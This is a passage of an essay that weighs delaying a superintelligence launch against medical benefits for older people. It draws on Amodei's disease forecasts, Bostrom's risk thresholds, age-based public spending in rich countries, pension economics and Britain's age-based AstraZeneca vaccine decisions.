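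Amodei's forecast includes preventing or curing nearly all infectious diseases, cutting cancer by 95% or more, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150. After that, people might gain years of life faster than they age, though he admits that biology may not allow it.

Some of these benefits would do much less for the old than for the young. Amodei expects medicine to prevent Alzheimer's disease but thinks existing damage may be very hard to reverse. Some of the most promising cancer drugs would attack tumours before they grow, and embryo screening for genetic disease helps only people not yet born.

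The 5 to 10 years also begin only when powerful AI exists. In June 2026 Amodei thought this was likely within a year or two if progress continued, so the whole forecast would come true 6 to 12 years after that date. About 68% of 80-year-olds live another 6 years, and about 31% live another 12. But treatments would arrive throughout that period, and an early one might keep someone alive long enough to receive a later one.

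His later statements are bolder. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), repeats that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years. In a November video for investors before Anthropic's sale of shares, he predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (TechSpot, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*, 2026). A forecast made to sell shares deserves some suspicion, but he made a similar one in the September essay while arguing for slower AI development, which we would not expect from someone using it only to attract investors.

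### Reasons for doubt

According to TechSpot, medical experts responded to the November forecast by saying that complete cures within ten years were impossible because the necessary trials take too long. This is a strong objection for diseases that develop slowly. A drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's has to be tested on healthy people for long enough that some of them would have fallen ill without it, and greater intelligence can't directly shorten that time.

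*Levers for Biological Progress*, an Asimov Press essay replying to Amodei, raises another doubt, about the research that comes before trials. It argues that high-quality biological data is scarce, and that without it even a superintelligence might not be able to use its full abilities. Amodei answers that AI would run the experiments that produce the data. That seems right in the long run, but somebody would have to build the laboratories first.

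The strongest sceptical case rests on population statistics. *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), by the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues, examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. It found that gains in life expectancy had slowed, and concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men were likely to reach 100 this century unless medicine could markedly slow ageing itself.

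The American figures show why life expectancy has become harder to raise. A 65-year-old can expect to live to 84.7, so if nobody died before 65, life expectancy at birth would rise from 79.0 to 84.7, a gain of less than six years. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century largely because fewer children died, and that gain can't be repeated. Amodei accepts that a second doubling would need different methods, so his remark that it would be "on trend" is weak support for the forecast.

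But Olshansky's conclusion doesn't apply if ageing can be slowed, which is what the optimists predict. The study is good evidence that curing diseases one at a time won't produce lifespans of 150. But it covers 1990 to 2019, when nobody had a way to slow ageing, so it can't show whether AI will find one.

### What had happened by late 2026

American life expectancy reached 79.0 years in 2024, the highest ever, according to 401(k) Specialist's *Record U.S. Life Expectancy Raises Bar for Retirement Readiness*. Little of the rise came from progress against the diseases of old age. Arias and colleagues attribute 45% of the improvements behind the 0.6-year gain over 2023 to fewer deaths from accidental injuries (including drug overdoses), 9% to fewer from heart disease and 6.5% to fewer from cancer.

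AI has begun to produce drug candidates that work in patients. In 2025 Zuojun Xu and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs that mostly affects older people. AI tools had helped choose both the biological target and the molecule. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups and was too short to show whether the drug helped them live longer.

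AI has also contributed to basic biology. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude discovered a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. Amodei's argument depends on discoveries of this kind, although the next steps can take a long time, as they did with CRISPR.

Trials of treatments for ageing itself face an extra problem because ageing takes decades. The geriatrician Nir Barzilai and colleagues designed a trial called TAME to test whether metformin, an old diabetes drug, delays the diseases of old age. They planned to follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for about six years. About a third of today's 80-year-olds would die in that time. Amodei wants regulators to prepare for surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcome that matters, such as a blood test that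 reliably tracks ageing. A trial using such a test might take months. Otherwise, the first proof that a drug slows ageing would probably come too late for most people who are 80 now.

### Slower and narrower routes

The old might get some of the benefit without a superintelligence. Suppose that better ordinary medicine, including drugs designed by AI, halved death rates at every age from 80 upwards, starting today. The share of 80-year-olds alive after ten years would rise from 44% to 66%, and after fifteen years from 17% to 41%. Their average remaining life would rise from 9.4 years to about 13.4. That gain is small compared with the end of ageing, but 80-year-olds would lose much less by waiting. If the risk were 10%, a year's delay would have to lower it by about 2.1 percentage points, instead of 4.4, to be worthwhile for them.

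Bostrom accepts that a treatment for ageing would justify a longer wait. He tests an extreme case in which death rates fall to those of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as superintelligence becomes possible. If people discount future years at 3%, the best pause becomes longer, but not dramatically, partly because he expects most safety progress to come early in the pause. With a 1.5% discount rate and a high starting risk, the wait can be very long.

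He thinks such a fall is unlikely to come quickly, since new treatments must go through trials and then reach the whole world. This is reasonable, but it also applies to his main models, in which death rates drop to their new level the moment a superintelligence is launched. A superintelligence might shorten the trials, but the treatments would still have to reach patients. A delay of a few years hardly matters to an average person who expects 1,400 more years, but it matters a great deal to an 80-year-old, and people often argue for speed on behalf of people that age.

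The online commenter DaystarEld objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is. That likelihood can change the answer greatly for some ages. Suppose there is a 50% chance that ordinary medicine will end ageing in 30 years and give everyone then alive another 1,400 years. A 40-year-old has an 81% chance of living until then, so the highest risk worth taking to launch now rather than never falls from 97% to about 57%. A 10% chance of the breakthrough lowers the limit to 89%. For an 80-year-old the limit stays above 99%, because hardly anybody lives to 110.

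DaystarEld concludes that the paper really takes the view of someone over 60 with cancer and no family. This is unfair to Bostrom's calculations, which use the average person's remaining life, but the objection is right that age matters. Slow medical progress gives people under about 50 a good alternative to a risky launch, but it gives people over 80 almost nothing unless the advances arrive within about ten years.

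Another proposal, made by Thayer (2026) in *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, is to direct AI at medicine and away from making itself more capable. This would be close to ideal if it worked, since the old would get treatments soon and the young would face less danger. But Amodei's tenfold speed-up comes from systems that can do everything a biologist does, including planning experiments and directing other people, not from specialised tools that analyse data. Such systems can do many other things as well. Narrow medical AI is safer but may produce treatments much more slowly.

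Amodei now favours a middle course. In September he argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) he rejects a full stop, partly because of the benefits. If cures were ten years away, a two-year delay would lower the share of today's 80-year-olds who live to see them from about 44% to about 31%. The share for ten-year-olds would hardly change.

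### Who would get the treatments first

Bostrom sets aside the question of which countries would benefit most. This matters here because a disaster would kill everyone, while a new treatment usually reaches rich patients in rich countries first. Amodei notes that medicines have a better record of reaching people than most technologies, but adds that wiping out infectious disease everywhere depends on poverty and inequality.

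If the treatment reached poor countries ten years later than rich ones, delaying the launch by a year would still cause about a year's worth of deaths in each country, though at different times. The head-count threshold in the delay case would stay near 0.76 percentage points. But if half of the people who would otherwise die never got the treatment, the threshold would fall to 0.38 percentage points, because a delay would cause half as many deaths while a disaster would still kill everybody. An 80-year-old in a country that had to wait 20 years would face the full risk with almost no chance of benefiting.

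Even if everyone got the treatment on the same day, groups that already die younger would have a smaller share of their members alive to receive it. According to life tables by Arias and colleagues, an American aged 60 has an 89% chance of living another 15 years if they are Asian, 79% if white, 72% if Black and 69% if American Indian or Alaska Native.

Unequal access is not in itself a good reason to block a treatment. In *The ethical implications of living longer*, a 2018 World Economic Forum article, a philosopher argues that it would be unjust for only the rich to live for centuries, but that a ban would make some people worse off and nobody better off. Nobody proposes banning transplants, though there are too few organs for everyone who needs one. Televisions became cheap over time, and a ban might delay the same happening with the treatment. The philosopher thinks governments should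 subsidise access as far as they can afford to.

This argument holds for a treatment such as a transplant, which does not endanger the patients who fail to get one. It does not hold for the launch of a dangerous technology, because a failed launch would kill people who were never going to receive its benefits. Those people could reasonably ask for guaranteed access before accepting any of the risk.

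The same article also raises a concern about the unborn. If people stopped dying of old age, the world might become overcrowded, in which case the philosopher would rather limit the number of children than ban longer lives. Some of the extra years for people alive now would then replace the lives of people who would otherwise have been born. This is no loss on a person-affecting view but could be a large one on an impersonal view.

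### Observations that would settle the question

Approval times will probably give the first evidence. If regulators start to approve drugs with very large effects in about a year instead of seven or eight, trials are less of an obstacle than sceptics believe. The next sign would be a regulator accepting a blood test or similar measurement as proof that a drug slows ageing.

Cancer death rates are one test of whether medical progress is speeding up. According to Amodei, they have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, or about 18% over ten years. A 95% fall in ten years would require a drop of about 26% every year. Even a few years of 5% or 10% declines would be a clear break with the past, and official statistics would show it within a year or two.

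The most direct measure is the death rate among 80-year-olds, which was 4.6% in the United States in 2024. If it fell towards 2% before anyone launched a superintelligence, old people would have more time to wait for a safer one. If it had barely moved by the mid-2030s, more than half of the people who are 80 today would be dead, and people who are now about 70 would have the strongest claim to a quick launch.

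## What public spending on the old shows

Launching the technology early would put the young at risk mostly to benefit the old. One argument for doing so is that rich societies already favour the old in their public spending, so rejecting an early launch would be inconsistent. Spending figures partly support this argument, but how strongly depends on which spending one counts.

### Spending by age in the United States

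In 2024 the US federal government spent $40,050 on each person aged 65 or over, 5.8 times the $6,860 it spent on each child. These figures come from the Urban Institute's yearly report *Kids' Share*, cited in the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *How Much Government Spending Goes to Children*. Children make up nearly a quarter of Americans but received 8% of federal spending, according to radio station KUNM's article on the same study, *New report finds federal investments in children are expected to continue declining* (2026). The Urban Institute expects children's share of spending to fall to about 6% by 2035.

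Another estimate shows a wider gap. Smetters (2026), in *How Federal Spending is Distributed by Age*, puts federal spending in 2025 at $43,700 for each person aged 65 or over, $7,300 for each adult from 26 to 64, and $4,300 for each person under 26. Of the $43,700, about $21,000 is Social Security, the public pension, and about $13,500 is Medicare, the public health insurance for the old. Smetters left out $2.6 trillion of the $7 trillion budget, mostly defence and interest on the national debt, because nobody can say which age group receives it. The figure for people under 26 is also too low in that it leaves out tax credits for families, as the economist Timothy Taylor points out in Conversable Economist's *How Federal Spending is Distributed to the Elderly, Working Age, and Children* (2026).

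Both estimates also leave out state and local governments, which pay for most schooling. Kearney and Pardue (2023), in *The Economic Case for Smart Investing in America's Youth*, added this spending for 2019, along with a small amount of private charity. States and localities spent $11,570 per child and only $1,267 per older person. This brought total spending to $17,401 per child and $30,456 per older person, and lowered the old-to-young ratio from 5.2 to 1.75. All-government figures for 2016 in the magazine *America* give a ratio of about 2.2.

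These totals can be roughly updated to 2024. State and local governments put about $880 billion into public schools that year, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Public School Spending Per Pupil Reaches Historic High in 2024* (2026). That is about $11,300 for each child in the country and brings the total per child to about $18,200. For older people, adding Kearney and Pardue's $1,267 to the federal figure gives about $41,300 per person.

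| Spending counted | Per older person | Per child | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal, 2025 (Smetters; "child" means under 26) | $43,700 | $4,300 | 10.2 |
| Federal, 2024 (*Kids' Share*) | $40,050 | $6,860 | 5.8 |
| All governments, 2024 (rough update) | $41,300 | $18,200 | 2.3 |
| All governments and charity, 2019 (Kearney and Pardue) | $30,456 | $17,401 | 1.75 |

The true ratio for 2024 is probably a little below 2.3, because states also spend on children's health and welfare. The Economic Policy Institute's *Kids vs. seniors* argued years ago that the federal ratio gets all the attention in Washington, while hardly anybody mentions state spending on children.

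### Other rich countries

The widest international comparison covers 29 rich countries in 2007–08. Vanhuysse, in *Intergenerational Justice in Aging Societies*, calculates an index of how far each country's social spending favours the old:

index = (spending on the old ÷ spending on everyone else) × (people aged 20–64 ÷ people aged 65 or over)

Spending on the old is mainly pensions and care. Spending on everyone else includes schools, universities, family benefits and unemployment pay. A country that spent 12% of national income on the old and 10% on everyone else, and had four people of working age for each older person, would score (12 ÷ 10) × 4 = 4.8.

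Poland had the highest score, at 8.6. Italy scored 6.8, Japan 6.4, Germany 4.2, Sweden 3.4, and Ireland and New Zealand 2.7. Even South Korea, with the lowest score, spent roughly two and a half times as much on each older person as on each younger one. The index probably understates how much spending favours the old, since it leaves out health care and excludes people under 20 when it divides the remaining spending per person.

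The data are almost twenty years old, but pensions still take about 16% of national income in Greece and Italy, 14.8% in Austria and 13.8% in France, according to *Portugal* (2025), a report by the Portuguese news agency Lusa on OECD figures.

### Preston's finding and what followed

The demographer Samuel Preston drew attention to this pattern in *Children and the Elderly* (1984), a lecture to American population researchers. The number of American children under 15 had fallen by about 7% since 1960, and the number of people aged 65 or over had risen by 54% in twenty years. Most of his audience would have expected these changes to leave more money for each child and less for each older person.

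In 1970, 24.6% of older Americans were poor, compared with 15.6% of children under 14. By 1982 the rate had fallen to 14.6% for the old and risen to about 23% for children. Those figures count only cash income. When Preston added the market value of benefits such as Medicare and food stamps, 3.5% of the old were poor, compared with 17.2% of children under six.

Public spending explains only part of this. Higher Social Security benefits were the main reason fewer old people were poor, but Preston attributed about 44% of the rise in child poverty to the growing share of children who lived with a mother and no father. Government spending per head was three times as high for the old as for the young in both 1960 and 1979, though both amounts grew quickly over that period. The cuts to children's programmes came after 1979. Children's share of payments from Medicaid, the public health insurance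 for the poor, fell from 14.9% to 11.9% in three years.

Preston also found that schools got worse as pupil numbers fell. Class sizes shrank, but teachers' pay fell by 12% after inflation in the decade to 1983, and many of the most able teachers left. Pay tended to fall further in states where the older population was growing fastest, which would fit with young and old competing for public money. But with only fifty states to compare, that relationship was too weak to rule out chance.

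Later figures show no steady decline in children's share of the federal budget. It reached 10.5% in 2010, the highest since at least 1960, according to Kearney and Pardue. It then fell to about 9% by 2019, jumped during the pandemic and fell again. Brookings' *Do Budget Commitments to the Old Shortchange the Young* finds little evidence in the long-run trends that spending on the old pushes out spending on children. So Preston was right that the old had gained a great deal, but the claim that they gained at children's expense has weaker support. That could change, since Kearney and Pardue expect pensions, Medicare and interest payments to squeeze other spending.

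### From budgets to risks

Someone could use these figures to argue for an early launch. In all 29 countries, the state spends far more on each older person than on each younger one, and has done so through many elections. On this argument, voters must think that the old have stronger claims, or at least that the young should bear large burdens for them. An early launch would be another such burden. A society that taxes the young heavily for the sake of the old would then have to explain any refusal to let the young run a risk for the same purpose.

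The argument can be put into numbers in the delay case. Suppose that people aged 65 or over are a tenth of the world's population and six-tenths of those who would die during a year's wait. These are round figures. If each of them counts *w* times as much as a younger person, the threshold becomes

*d* = 62 million × (0.4 + 0.6*w*) ÷ [8.2 billion × (0.9 + 0.1*w*)]

With *w* = 1, this is the head-count figure of 0.76 percentage points. Using the American federal ratio of about 6 as the weight raises it to 2.0 points, and using the all-government ratio of about 2 raises it to 1.1. With either weight, lowering the risk from 10% to 9% would no longer justify a year's delay.

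All this assumes that spending more on people means valuing their lives more. A state might spend more on them for at least four other reasons.

### Deferred pay

Many Americans think they are owed Social Security because they paid into it while they worked. Kearney and Pardue note that children haven't paid into any program and have no similar promise. If a pension is deferred pay, it isn't evidence about whose life matters more, just as a firm doesn't rank people's lives by paying a retired engineer more than an apprentice.

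This explains a good deal of the American pattern, but not all of it. Smetters reports that general taxes pay for almost 45% of Medicare, and that many past retirees received more than their contributions would have earned. Contributions also only partly explain the differences between countries. Among Vanhuysse's 29 countries, Belgium had the fifth-highest social security contributions as a share of national income, but the fourth-lowest tilt towards the old.

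### Illness

Medicare accounts for nearly a third of Smetters's figure for older people. The old receive more medical care mainly because they are ill more often, and a health service that treated equal needs equally would still spend most of its money on them. In England, where NICE's severity weights often favour younger patients, the old still use a large share of the health budget.

Health care is the part of the budget most like the launch, because both buy extra life. Health spending shows that societies will pay a lot to keep old people alive, but not that they would pay more for an old person's life than for a young one's. American regulators have to make that comparison when they value a reduction in the risk of death, and they use the same figure for every age. That implies a weight of at most 1, and counting years of life would lower it.

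### What parents spend

Most spending on children never appears in a government budget. Researchers studied ten European countries and counted public money, money passed within families, and the monetary value of the hours parents spend on care. In total, a child received resources worth about 73% of what a mid-career worker earns, and an older person about 31%. In a World Economic Forum (2018) article, the researchers describe Europe as a continent of "pro-elderly welfare states" within societies of strongly child-oriented families.

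If those totals set the weight, an older person counts about 0.42 times as much as a younger one, and the threshold in the delay case falls to 0.53 points. The calculation is crude because it treats everyone under 65 like a child and the value of an hour of parents' time is partly a guess. Still, the result is about a quarter of the 2.0 points that the same reasoning gave using the federal budget, and the argument provides no basis for choosing between the two sets of accounts.

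The state may spend more on the old because families spend more on the young. Preston observed that American families had gradually handed the support of old parents to the government but kept supporting children themselves. He also thought this had made adults less willing to pay for other people's children, whom they saw as the result of a private choice.

### Older voters

Preston argued that the old do well in politics because both old people and workers vote for the interests of the old. Workers might otherwise have to support their parents, and they expect to be old themselves. Children cannot vote, and no adult expects to be a child again. In the 1982 congressional elections, 65% of Americans aged 65 to 74 voted, more than twice the rate among people in their twenties.

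Smetters describes a model in which this result follows from self-interest alone. As an invented example, suppose people work for two twenty-year stages and are retired for a third, and wages grow by half from one stage to the next. A worker pays $100 into the pension scheme when young and $150 in middle age. When this worker retires, the young and the middle-aged each pay $225, so if the groups are equal in size the pension is $450.

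Money invested at 3.5% a year doubles in twenty years, so the same contributions would have grown to $700 in the market. A selfish young worker therefore votes against the scheme. By middle age, the worker can't recover the first $100, and the remaining $150 would grow to only $300, less than the scheme would pay. The worker now votes to keep the scheme, as do the retired. Middle-aged workers might like to stop paying now and restart the scheme when they retire, but the next generation might then refuse to pay for them. So a majority votes to keep the scheme at every election, though each cohort would have done better without it.

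The model explains well why pension schemes last, but is less good at explaining why they differ so much between countries. Sweden and Greece had similar shares of old people, but Greece spent seven times as much on each older person as on each younger one, while Sweden spent 3.4 times as much. Poland and New Zealand both had younger populations, but their ratios were 8.6 and 2.7. Vanhuysse concludes that long-standing habits of government matter more than the age of the population.

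To the extent that votes explain the spending, it shows who has power, so it is a poor guide to what the young owe the old. It also doesn't reflect the interests of the unborn, who have no votes. As a remedy, Vanhuysse proposes giving parents half an extra vote for each child.

### A transfer within one life

Daniels's argument that everyone ages is a better defence of spending more on the old, because it doesn't depend on their lives mattering more. Preston thought that many people already reason this way, and see most programmes for the old as a way to "transfer resources to ourselves over the life cycle." Philosophers call Daniels's theory the prudential lifespan account.

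The theory has two steps. The first is to use a general theory of justice to decide what each person should have over a whole life. The second is to ask how a prudent planner would divide that share between childhood, working life and old age if they didn't know their current age and had to live under the resulting rules at every stage. Whatever the planner would choose is fair between age groups.

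Americans who reach 65 live to 84.7 on average. On the rough 2024 figures, an American who lives that long would receive about $330,000 of public spending before turning 18 and about $810,000 after 65. If the rules never changed, everyone who lived to that age would receive both sums.

The account does not show that this particular division is a good one. A prudent planner would probably move some money from old age to childhood, because money spent early can raise a person's income for decades. Kearney and Pardue review research on food, health care and schooling for poor children, and report that such spending often recovers much of its cost because the children later pay more tax and receive less in benefits. They also cite a calculation that giving every poor American child the average Social Security benefit, then $17,112 a year, would have cut the number of poor children from over ten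 million to about 413,000.

The philosopher Juliana Bidadanure keeps Daniels's planner in her 2021 book *Justice Across Ages* but thinks that prudence leaves some things out. She argues that birth cohorts should do about as well as one another over their whole lives, and that young and old should be able to treat each other as equals at every moment, with neither group dominating the other or shutting it out of public life. The second requirement explains what is wrong with McKerlie's city, where the old live in miserable homes after a pleasant youth. It also rules out keeping young adults out of steady work and parliament while telling them that their turn will come. Bidadanure supports a basic income and quotas for young members of parliament.

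Her second requirement applies to the launch in a way that Daniels's planner does not. If people in their sixties decided alone on a risk that could take seven decades of life from a ten-year-old, the child could object to how they made the decision, even if the risk turned out to be worth taking.

### Cohorts of different sizes

Pensions raise the problem that Daniels treats separately, of one birth cohort getting a worse return than another. Most compulsory public pensions are pay-as-you-go, meaning that today's workers pay for today's pensions, as the OECD's *Old-age pensions* explains. What each worker pays therefore depends on how many pensioners there are:

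contribution rate = pension as a share of wages × pensioners per worker

OECD countries had 22 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64 in 2000 and 33 in 2025, and will have 52 by 2050, according to the OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025). If everyone of working age had a job and the pension were half the average wage, workers would have to pay 11% of their wages to fund it in 2000, 16.5% in 2025 and 26% in 2050. Keeping the rate at 16.5% in 2050 would mean cutting the pension to about 32% of the average wage.

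Somebody who was 30 in 2000 paid the low rate for years and, at 80 in 2050, will draw a pension that costs the next cohort far more. Governments can reduce this burden by raising the pension age, but the change usually applies to people who have not yet retired. In a 1982 poll that Preston cites, support for raising the pension age for later retirees was 13 points higher among older Americans than among other people.

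Today's young generation is therefore already likely to get a worse return than its grandparents did. If it also accepted extra risk for its grandparents' sake, it would bear a second burden.

### Public debt

Governments can also pass costs to later generations by borrowing. Vanhuysse divides each government's debt by the country's population under 15. In 2011 the result was $6,400 per child in Estonia, $267,000 in Germany, $308,000 in Italy and $794,000 in Japan.

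These numbers exaggerate the burden, or at least misstate who bears it. A government owes much of its debt to its own citizens, and their children will inherit the bonds. Vanhuysse admits that high debt matters much less to those children than to children whose parents own none. The numbers also leave out whatever the borrowing paid for, such as roads and schools, and they rise when fewer babies are born, even without new borrowing. The yearly interest cost is easier to interpret. In 2024 the US government paid $880 billion in interest, $348 billion more than it spent on children.

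A successful launch could also lighten the burden of debt. At the 10% growth rate in one of Jones's examples, national income doubles in a little over seven years, so a fixed debt would halve relative to income. The young would gain most, because they have the most years of repayment ahead. This prospect also gives heavily indebted governments a financial reason to prefer speed.

### A loss that nobody repays

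A pension scheme can compensate workers for their contributions by paying them later. A ten-year-old killed by a failed launch could not be compensated later. Pension schemes have a milder version of this problem, since people who die at 60 have paid in for decades and get little or nothing back, but the schemes don't cause those deaths, as the launch would cause the child's.

A technology that extended life by centuries would also upset the pension scheme, because 45 years of work cannot pay for several centuries of retirement. No government could keep its promise of a pension for life from age 65. A 30-year-old who had paid in for ten years would lose that money, though few people would mind losing it in exchange for the extra centuries.

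One could also apply Daniels's planner to the delay case. A planner who didn't know their own age would have an equal chance of being anyone now alive. If a successful launch would give everybody the same very long life, the planner would want the best chance of living to receive it, which leads back to the head count and its threshold of about 0.76 points. So the planner might accept several times as much spending on an 80-year-old as on a child, but would give the 80-year-old's life no extra weight when the choice was about survival.

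### Young workers and the owners of AI

AI may move income between age groups well before anyone builds a superintelligence. Three studies from 2026 disagree on whether there are signs of this among young workers. In August, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread job loss. In October, the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and youth hiring in Canada had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI.

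Some of the disagreement may come from what each study measured. A firm that needs fewer beginners stops hiring before it dismisses anybody, so one would expect hiring to fall first while employment holds steady, as in France. The Canadian result suggests that a weak job market can look like an effect of AI. AI has probably made it harder to start out in some occupations, at least in the United States, but it is too early to say that a whole cohort will earn less over its lifetime.

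If AI does harm the job prospects of people who were 22 to 25 in 2026, transfers between age groups would not make up for it. Later cohorts may train for different jobs and avoid the loss, in which case it would fall on one birth cohort, born between about 2000 and 2004, and nothing in Daniels's scheme would even it out. Pensions could make the loss worse. In Smetters's model, the return that workers get on their contributions equals the growth of total taxable pay. If AI raised profits and held down wages, the economy could boom while young workers got lower and lower returns on their contributions.

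The gains would go to whoever owned the companies, the chips and the land under the data centres. Older people are more likely to own such assets because they have had longer to save. Gibson-Davis and Percheski (2018), in *Children and the Elderly*, found that the wealth gap in dollars between older American households and those with children grew from 1989 to 2013. Their data end long before the AI boom, so they show only who was in a good position to benefit from it. Wealth is also very unequal within each age group. Many old people own little besides a house, and a worker of 30 may hold shares through a pension fund.

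Governments can correct a shift of this kind with taxes, but they cannot correct a disaster that way. Vanhuysse recommends higher taxes on inheritance or wealth, and more spending on early education. But an inheritance tax raises money only when owners die. If a technology ended ageing, people who were rich at its launch could keep their shares for centuries before their children inherited them. A government that wanted the young to share in the gains would have to tax wealth while its owners were alive.

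## What was decided in the Covid-19 pandemic

Government budgets show how much money a society will move from the young to the old, but not how much bodily risk it will put on the young to protect the old. The Covid-19 pandemic forced governments to decide about both. The virus killed mostly old people, while the young bore many of the burdens of fighting it, including lost schooling, lost work and a few serious vaccine injuries.

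### How steeply the risk rose with age

The infection fatality rate is the share of infected people who die. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) combined estimates of deaths with surveys of blood samples to estimate this rate for the months before vaccines. The estimates were 0.0023% at age 7, 0.057% at 30, 1.0% at 60 and 20% at 90, with a range of about 15% to 29% for the oldest group. By these estimates, an infected 90-year-old was almost 9,000 times as likely to die as an infected seven-year-old.

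Andrew Levin and colleagues' earlier analysis of 27 studies, summarised in the review *The SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, found a similar pattern. The table combines their rates with rounded American life expectancies.

| Age | Deaths per 100,000 infections | Years left without Covid | Years of life lost per 100,000 infections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 70 | 140 |
| 25 | 10 | 55 | 550 |
| 55 | 400 | 27 | 11,000 |
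| 65 | 1,400 | 20 | 28,000 |
| 75 | 4,600 | 13 | 60,000 |
| 85 | 15,000 | 7 | 105,000 |

Levin's group estimated that 8.4% of infected 80-year-olds died, nearly twice an 80-year-old's ordinary chance of dying within a year. An infection shortened an 80-year-old's life expectancy by about nine and a half months and a ten-year-old's by about half a day. These figures probably overstate the loss for the old, because many who died were already ill and might not have lived as long as others their age.

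### The AstraZeneca vaccine in Britain

In late February 2021, British vaccine advisers first heard of a few people who had developed blood clots with a low platelet count after AstraZeneca's vaccine. The clots were more common in younger adults, who were at least risk from the virus.

The Winton Centre, a Cambridge University group that worked on explaining risks to the public, compared the clots with the intensive-care admissions that the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks. Its *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) gives these figures per 100,000 people vaccinated. "Low exposure" means 2 new infections a day per 10,000 people, roughly the British level in March 2021, and "high exposure" means 20, roughly the level at the peak of the second wave.

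| Age | Admissions prevented, low exposure | Admissions prevented, high exposure | Serious clots caused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 24.9 | 0.8 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 51.5 | 0.5 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 95.6 | 0.4 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 127.7 | 0.2 |

When exposure to the virus was low, the vaccine prevented about 70 admissions for every clot it caused among people in their sixties, but among people in their twenties the clots it caused outnumbered the admissions it prevented. When exposure was high, it prevented six admissions for every clot even among people in their twenties. The comparison is rough because a clot and an admission are not equally serious. It also leaves out milder hospital cases, long Covid and any protection after the sixteenth week.

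The same figures can be used to estimate the harm from waiting for a vaccine without the clot risk, which makes this a small version of the delay case. At low exposure, each week without protection led to about 0.9 more admissions per 100,000 people in their sixties, more than four times their total clot risk from the vaccine. For people in their twenties the figure was about 0.05 a week, so they could wait about 22 weeks before the added admissions equalled their clot risk. At high exposure they could wait only two and a half weeks.

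The official advice followed this logic. On 7 April 2021 the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), which advises the British government on vaccines, said that healthy adults under 30 should preferably have a different vaccine (JCVI 2021). By the end of that month infections had dropped to about 0.6 a day per 10,000 people. By the Winton Centre's method, the vaccine would then prevent about 0.8 admissions per 100,000 people in their thirties, no more than the number of clots it was estimated in April to cause in that group. Reports of clots were also rising. According to the UK government's *JCVI advises on COVID-19 vaccine for people aged under 40* (2021), the regulator had received 242 by 28 April, or 10.5 per million first or unknown doses.

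On 7 May the committee raised the limit to 40. JCVI's *Use of the AstraZeneca COVID-19 (AZD1222) vaccine* (2021) makes the change conditional on infections staying low, other vaccines being available, and the switch not slowing the programme. If any of these conditions failed, people in their thirties were better off with the AstraZeneca vaccine than with none. The regulator, the MHRA, still judged that the benefits exceeded the risks for the vast majority of people, though it said the balance was closer for the young.

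### Whether the young should take a risk for the old

At low exposure, the AstraZeneca vaccine caused 0.3 more clots than it prevented admissions per 100,000 people in their twenties. The Winton Centre noted that its figures did not include the protection that vaccinating young people might also have given others, such as their grandparents. Including this benefit could easily have reversed the result, because preventing one admission among other people for every 330,000 young people vaccinated would have made up the difference. Someone who simply adds up harms across all ages would probably have kept giving young adults the AstraZeneca vaccine if no other vaccine had been available.

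Some healthy people under 30 were near the front of the queue because they might infect somebody vulnerable. They included care workers, unpaid carers and people living with a patient who had a weak immune system. The April advice steered them to other vaccines too. The committee did not think that protecting others justified exposing these young people to the extra risk.

*Second Witness Statement of Wei Shen Lim* (Lim, 2024) explains the reasoning of the committee, which Lim chaired on Covid matters. Its members agreed that vaccination should on balance benefit the person vaccinated. They were clearest about this for children, and thought it unacceptable to vaccinate a child mainly for the sake of an adult who could be vaccinated instead.

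In September 2021 the UK's Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation judged that the benefit to healthy children aged 12 to 15 was only marginally greater than the known harms, which included rare heart inflammation, and declined to recommend vaccinating all of them. It suggested that ministers ask the four chief medical officers about the wider effects. The medical officers recommended one dose, mainly because it would reduce disruption to schooling, which was also a benefit to the children themselves.

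Protecting the old influenced the decisions indirectly. The committee worried that a badly judged warning to the young would put people of all ages off vaccines, and it insisted on vaccinating quickly because models predicted another wave once restrictions ended. Britain also had enough Pfizer and Moderna vaccine for the under-40s, so it could spare the young the clot risk with almost no harm to the old. Without those supplies, it would have faced a harder choice between sparing the young that risk and protecting the old.

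### Who got the vaccine first

Britain first vaccinated care-home residents and their carers, then people of 80 and over along with frontline health and care workers, and then worked down the ages to 50. People with certain illnesses became eligible partway through. Lim's two main reasons for going by age are that it was the strongest single predictor of severe illness and that simple age-based programmes have usually reached more people.

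The main alternative to vaccinating the old first was to start with working-age people, because they spread the virus most. A working group found this credible and thought it might prevent more infections, but it would protect the old only after a large share of the population had been vaccinated. Supplies were short at first, and nobody yet knew how well the vaccines would stop transmission, so the group feared this approach would lead to many avoidable deaths. Indonesia vaccinated health workers first and then working-age adults, partly because it had little evidence on how its Chinese-made vaccine worked in older people.

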